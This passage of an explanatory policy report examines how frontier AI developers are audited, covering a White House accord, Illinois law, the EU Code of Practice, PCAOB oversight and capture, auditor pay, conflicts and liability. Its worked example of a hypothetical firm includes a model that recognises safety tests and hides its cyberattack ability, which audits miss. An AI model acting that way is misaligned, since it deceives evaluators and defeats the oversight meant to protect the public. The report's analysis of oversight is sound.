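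The board committees may also meet before they have received anything from an auditor. Their deadline is the same day as the one for the internal standards, and the companies have only promised to "aim" for it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor by December 31, meet every listed deadline and still have no audit report by the summer.

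Even the auditor's task has changed. The accord calls for someone to assess whether a company's controls work. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Assessing controls could mean checking once a year whether Tarnfield's alarms go off when a model tries to reach the internet. Monitoring safety suggests watching the model continuously, which takes different skills and many more people.

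Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might let a team of specialists inspect its systems for six months, while the other might pay a firm that had helped to build its controls to spend two weeks on a few of them.

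Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman, which has certified Anthropic, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. That commercial interest doesn't weaken the main point, which anyone can confirm by reading two pages. It is more apparent in the proposed remedy, because accreditation for management systems would not prove that a firm could assess a frontier model.

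The accord's drafters could have borrowed some conditions from an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had published eleven days before the signing. The letter asked that no frontier company own or govern its evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, and that they accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asked companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them disclose their methods, findings and terms of access and explain where they disagreed. Illinois law includes the condition on payment, and its ban on financial interests would stop a developer from owning its auditor. It also requires the auditor's report to explain the methods and the information reviewed. But it doesn't clearly forbid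 other business between developer and auditor, and it requires only one auditor. Many of the letter's signatories work in the field and would benefit from more demand for evaluators, but most of its conditions also restrict them.

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" may allow a company to comply by having one model tested, without an audit.

The commitment may change little for some of the six companies. Anthropic already has a METR team inside the company and could present it as the external evaluator that the accord requires, though METR would be an unusual hire because it doesn't accept money from AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's account of the December meeting names no auditors for any of the companies, which had four weeks left to appoint them.

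### A federal licence for auditors

The US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would fill some of these gaps by licensing private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would issue the licences. IVOs would audit developers twice a year, and federal rules would set minimum standards.

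A discussion draft is a text that members of Congress circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so unless Congress acts very quickly, the proposal will have to start over in the next Congress.

The case for licensing auditors is that a licensing body could bar a careless one from auditing anyone again. Under the Illinois law and the accord, an auditor that overlooks 23 accounts faces no penalty unless its clients or a court object. Minimum standards set by rule could also stop developers from grading themselves against deliberately vague promises, and the government could update a rule more quickly than a statute. Two audits a year would suit the pace of AI better than one, but even that is less frequent than under AIUC-1. Desai notes that AIUC-1 requires agents to be retested every quarter.

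But the licensing body would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit, and at the start of 2026 it had substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart. A licence would also mean little until the government had written the standards, and nobody yet has validated tests to put in them. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, auditing six developers twice a year would cost between $3.6m and $7.2m a year in total, which the companies could easily afford. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because the field has only a few hundred specialists. If developers could choose among licensed auditors, they could also still look for the most lenient. Virginia has taken a more cautious approach with SB 384, a bill that provides for a study of IVOs.

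### Outside tests in Europe and the audits that other states dropped

The EU relies more on outside evaluations of frontier models than on audits of the companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, and to give them adequate access, time and information.

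A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but the developer judges who is qualified, and a company that offered poor terms might well get no suitable applicants.

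Under the Code, unlike in Illinois, a regulator with its own technical staff sees the evidence, though it doesn't choose the evaluator. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, including the results of any outside evaluation or the reasons for not having one. The office can demand more information and fine companies that break the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

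California and New York came close to requiring audits before Illinois did. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as otherwise very similar, and Latham & Watkins find "no analog" to Illinois's audit duty in the other two. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, and New York's RAISE Act also began with a yearly audit requirement. Legislators removed both clauses in 2025 before the final votes. The likeliest reason is that the sponsors were narrowing their bills to overcome opposition from the technology industry, though other duties in the bills were also in dispute.

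California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of a bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the riskiness of their uses. Much of the Illinois audit clause closely follows that bill, including the requirement for a lead auditor's signature. But SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to write binding rules on how auditors worked and stayed independent, and Illinois did not copy that part.

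## Proposals for keeping AI auditors competent and independent

Most ideas for tightening the rules in Illinois and the White House accord come from financial auditing, where a separate body inspects the auditors' work.

### A body that inspects the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Accounting firms must register with the board before auditing companies listed in the United States. The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms and their audits, and brings enforcement cases (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*, 2026). It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

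Firms with at least 100 listed clients get an inspection every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In a file like EY's on Wirecard, they would look for confirmation from the bank. An audit without enough evidence counts as deficient even if the client's accounts turn out to be right. These deficiency rates come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025):

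| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, since the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky. Still, all of these auditors were registered and worked under detailed standards, and many signed opinions without enough evidence, which registration alone would not have revealed.

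Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the finding from Gujarat that auditors reported more accurately after an unexpected back-check.

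Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to be a nonprofit so that it can pay more than a government agency. A government would give final approval to its standards. The nonprofit could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which would reveal more than reading the first auditor's files. If six developers were each audited once a year, the nonprofit could inspect every audit. But one bad audit would change the share of deficient audits by 17 percentage points, so that share would be a poor guide to whether auditing was improving.

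Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues that the board's inspections encourage auditors to concentrate on proving they followed procedures instead of showing that they found material problems (Thomson Reuters, *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*). An AI auditor with the same incentive might keep perfect notes of 30 interviews about the security of model weights and never ask about the research cluster. An overseer could counter this by scoring auditors on the problems they find. For example, with a senior manager's consent, it could plant a few harmless dummy accounts in a company's permission system and check whether the auditor reported them.

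### How the overseer could be captured

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The SEC would have taken over its duties within a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision changed policy rather than the budget and so needed 60 votes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The Senate then dropped the provision from the bill.

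The SEC could weaken the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) without abolishing it. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362m, and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reports. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

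Some changes point towards stricter enforcement. PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) lists five new enforcement units and a warning to 97 firms that they could lose their registration. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky audits, and says this could let the PCAOB inspect more of them (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). The Boeing case raises the concern that the PCAOB may not keep enough experts to check those assessments.

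The big four's deficiency rate fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, and EY's fell from 28% to 5%. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credited a $1bn investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical of the improvement in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Extending earlier trends would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the big four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Firms can privately challenge findings before publication, first to the board and then to the SEC, where the official with power to rule on such challenges is a former EY partner. EY's report is dated two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's, which might mean that EY had challenged a finding.

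Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the other figures don't settle the matter. Two smaller firms also improved, BDO from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton from 48% to 33%, which fits either better auditing or softer inspections. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they picked in 2025, so they had not stopped looking for problems. But the auditors of brokerages probably have less political influence than the big four. Confidentiality rules may prevent the PCAOB from explaining what happened. An overseer for AI could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and at whose request.

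Brundage and colleagues suggest making the overseer harder to capture by funding it from several sources and choosing many of its board members from outside both AI and auditing. Choosing outsiders would not be enough alone, because US law already limits accountants to two of the PCAOB's five seats and an accountant now chairs the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove the overseer's board members. No single government could then take over the board, but each would have to entrust secrets about its companies' security to a body partly chosen by the others.

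### Who pays and who appoints

Even with a ban on fees that depend on the result, auditors still hope the company will hire them again. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. They list industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one.

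The PCAOB is already funded by a levy. Listed companies and brokerages are due to pay $306m for 2026, though they still pay their own auditors separately. A levy for AI audits could be much smaller. If the companies it covered had combined revenue of $120bn, a levy of 0.01% would raise $12m a year, enough for six audits at $2m each.

Under a levy, the auditor who reported Tarnfield's 63 accounts would not lose Tarnfield's fee, as long as Tarnfield had no say in the next appointment. But whoever sets the levy could cut funding for all the auditors at once. The SEC cut the PCAOB's levy by 18.4% for 2026. Writing the percentage into law would make such cuts harder, but would also make the levy slower to raise when audits became more expensive.

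There is better evidence for changing who appoints the auditor than for changing who pays. Random assignment of auditors was associated with better budgets in Italian towns, and it was one of several reforms that together made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. Random assignment might give an AI company an auditor who doesn't understand its systems. A regulator could address this by choosing only among firms with the right specialists and assigning the selected firm for several years.

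A regulator that can choose any auditor could also misuse that power, for instance by sending a hostile firm to a company that had criticised the government. A public draw would limit this, but it needs enough candidates. If five firms could audit Tarnfield and two had advised it, only three would be eligible, and Tarnfield could start trying to win favour with all of them before the draw.

Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers are "natural principals" for auditors because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two co-authors work for AIUC, whose business includes insuring AI agents. The paper says that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Policy limits also cap insurers' losses.

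An insurer that wants accurate audits may still have no reason to publish the findings or to get weaknesses fixed. If an audit raises the estimated chance of a $20m claim from 1% to 3%, the insurer can add $400,000 to the premium and leave the weakness in place. A duty to report serious findings to a regulator would address the secrecy, but would not by itself get the weakness fixed.

### Rules on ties in a small field

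Rules on conflicts of interest are cheaper to adopt than a new payment system, but they remove people from an already small field.

In other fields, regulators often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. A specialist whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Large accounting firms would easily meet either, but a strict limit could exclude the specialists who know most about frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that specialists could take on other clients and other kinds of work.

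Auditors' other work cannot safely include advising the companies they audit. ISO/IEC 42006 already forbids certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, and a similar rule for frontier audits would prevent an auditor from checking controls it had designed. Auditors would lose the income from advising, which matters most to small firms.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Some auditors may be willing to sell but unable to, because many AI companies are private and their shares are hard to sell at short notice. A lesser problem is that an auditor with a pension may own a very small stake in several AI developers through index funds without having chosen to.

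Waiting periods for former employees would shrink the pool further. Suppose 20 people know enough about protecting model weights to examine Tarnfield. If six of them left the company in the past two years, four others own its shares and five more have advised it, strict rules would leave only five eligible. As a compromise, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. A former Tarnfield engineer could list the places where copies of the weights are likely to be, while someone else counted the accounts and wrote up the finding. Brundage and colleagues concede that the lead auditor might become a front for the subcontractor, though this could also happen without the rule. They suggest making the lead auditor sign the findings.

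Compulsory rotation reduces the future fees that an auditor risks losing by reporting honestly. In the earlier fee example, Tarnfield's auditor had five more years of fees to come, so an honest report cost it an expected $4m. With only one more year of fees to come, the expected cost would be $0.8m. In the last year it would be zero, unless the auditor hoped to sell Tarnfield other services afterwards.

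Rotating auditors does little good if the next client also wants a lenient auditor. Gujarat limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and many still made up their readings. Rotation also loses knowledge, because each new firm has to learn the company's systems. Rotating only the lead partner, as American law requires, preserves more of that knowledge, but the firm still risks losing the client's fees.

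All of these rules would be less burdensome if more people could audit AI companies. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave while traditional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither can assess everything. Joint teams could combine their skills. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers, including graduate students, and accrediting people in specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Academics have fewer business ties than consultants, but some will want research grants or jobs from the companies they audit, so they would need to disclose those interests too.

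### Lawsuits against auditors

Tarnfield might sue its auditor over a harsh report that drove away customers, and people harmed by a theft might sue over a lenient report that hid the danger. Protecting auditors from lawsuits by Tarnfield would make it less risky for them to report honestly, but extending that protection to lawsuits by victims would also make it less risky to be lenient.

Making auditors liable to victims has an obvious appeal after the PIP case, but AI auditors earn very little compared with the damage they might fail to prevent. Suppose Tarnfield's auditor, which is paid $2m a year, thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a court will make it pay for $2bn of damage. The expected cost equals its whole annual fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that liability will lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking.

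A cap on damages would keep auditors in the market, but how well the capped damages deter leniency depends on the chance of exposure. In the fee example, leniency saves the auditor an expected $4m. Suppose the law capped damages at ten times the yearly fee, or $20m, and the auditor had to pay the full amount whenever a lenient audit was exposed. With a 5% chance of exposure, the auditor would expect to pay $1m, which is less than it saves. With a 25% chance, which might require back-checks, it would expect to pay $5m, which is more than it saves. The deterrent would be weaker in both cases if the auditor's insurer covered the damages.

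Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, or conditional legal protection, for auditors who report honest but unwelcome findings. Auditors would have to test in good faith under disclosed rules, protect sensitive information and report weaknesses responsibly. It would also stop companies from suspending the accounts auditors use for testing. It would not give blanket immunity, and Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

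Developers could promise most of this in contracts without waiting for a law. However, a court might decide only afterwards whether an auditor had met the conditions, and by then a small firm could have spent a year's income on lawyers. Requiring a company that loses such a case to pay both sides' legal costs would help.

### Public auditors, private auditors and licensed regulators

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software and company accounts. From these they drew a three-step way of deciding who should audit:

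1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risk is severe or poorly understood, if claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information. Critical audits should go to a public body or to auditors it appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits and they don't involve secrets, private firms may do them better.
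3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly when testing an AI model for dangerous abilities requires access to its internals. Private firms under public oversight would audit governance and most security, and run simple benchmark tests. At Tarnfield, a private firm could check who had approved the model's release, while a government team tested whether the model without its safeguards could help someone make a weapon. It is less clear which of them should count the accounts that can read the model's weights, because the task is routine but the list would be useful to a thief.

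The plan needs a large public staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States and the EU might each need hundreds of employees for AI audits. At the start of 2026, the US government's AI testing body had far fewer.

The comparison found that public bodies are more involved where audits are more critical, but the paper states that it did not measure effectiveness. It assumes that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risk, and some of its measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Aviation ranks among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet its regulator relied on Boeing's own employees to approve much of the 737 MAX.

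In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that a government license private regulators to achieve outcomes it chooses. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. They would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short. A private regulator could change its tests within days and match AI companies' salaries, which few government agencies can do. The federal draft bill on licensed auditors (IVOs) has a similar structure.

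Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as drivers in New York seem to have done with garages. Hadfield and Clark answer that competition should affect only the method, because the government sets the outcome. This works if the government can observe the outcome, such as how often AI agents leaked customers' files. It could then withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients leaked too many. But it cannot wait for catastrophes to happen, so for those risks it would have to test models or repeat audits itself, and would need many of the experts that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

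Some proposals would also shield developers who submit to an audit from lawsuits. If Tarnfield expected to pay $50m a year in damages and any licensed auditor's approval would remove that cost, it would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest where users deliberately misuse a model in ways that the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

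### One audit under two designs

Suppose Tarnfield has five problems this year. Its model weights are open to 63 accounts, though the limit is 40, and its list of copies of the weights leaves out one on the research cluster. It ran a promised safety test on an older version of the model, not the one it released. The 40-account limit would not stop a foreign intelligence service. And the model recognises safety tests and hides some of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

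In the design where the company pays its auditor, Tarnfield asks three firms to bid, proposes an audit of its production servers, and hires the firm that raises the fewest objections. In the other design, an overseer picks a qualified firm at random and assigns it for three years. A levy pays the firm $2m a year, and the firm decides what to examine. Within two weeks, a second team arrives unannounced and rechecks 60 of the 300 facts the first team recorded.

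| Problem | Company-pays | Assigned, with back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 23 extra accounts | The auditor may play them down as an "opportunity for improvement" | Probably reported, since the auditor loses no fee by reporting them |
| Missing copy of the weights | Outside the agreed scope | Found only if one of the teams looks beyond Tarnfield's list |
| Test on the wrong version | Missed if the auditor accepts Tarnfield's summary | Dated records reveal it, unless Tarnfield falsified them |
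| Limit of 40 too loose | Passes, because Tarnfield follows its own rule | The teams may disagree, with no standard to settle it |
| Hidden cyberattack ability | Missed | Missed if both teams use similar tests |

The audit Tarnfield pays for could still go well. Protiviti criticised Facebook heavily even though Facebook had chosen it, and a careful firm might refuse Tarnfield's scope or report all 63 accounts. Tarnfield might also pick the most skilled firm available and speak more freely to people it trusted. But nothing in the design would expose a firm that accepted the scope and didn't report all the accounts.

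Back-checks would catch repeated dishonesty more reliably than a single lie. If the assigned auditor misreported one of the 300 facts, a random recheck of 60 would include it only 20% of the time. If the auditor misreported five, the recheck would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. The overseer could do better by always rechecking the most important facts, such as the number of accounts.

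A second team that only repeats recorded facts will miss anything the first team never looked for, such as the copy on the research cluster, so it would need time for questions of its own. The first team could also use the rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, under which an auditor assumes the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Tarnfield refused all access to the research cluster, the team could state in its report that it had to assume the cluster held unprotected weights.

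Neither design solves the last two problems in the table. Someone still has to decide which attackers Tarnfield must be able to keep out, and someone has to invent a test that the model cannot recognise. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a test is outdated, having a second team run it would only add false confidence.

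Assignment also has risks. The draw could pick the weakest of the qualified firms and leave Tarnfield with it for three years. The auditor might hope for a job at Tarnfield, which a levy does nothing to prevent. The design also depends on the overseer's budget. If a hostile government cut that budget and the second team stopped coming, the auditor would have a guaranteed fee, a three-year post and little to lose by doing as little work as possible.
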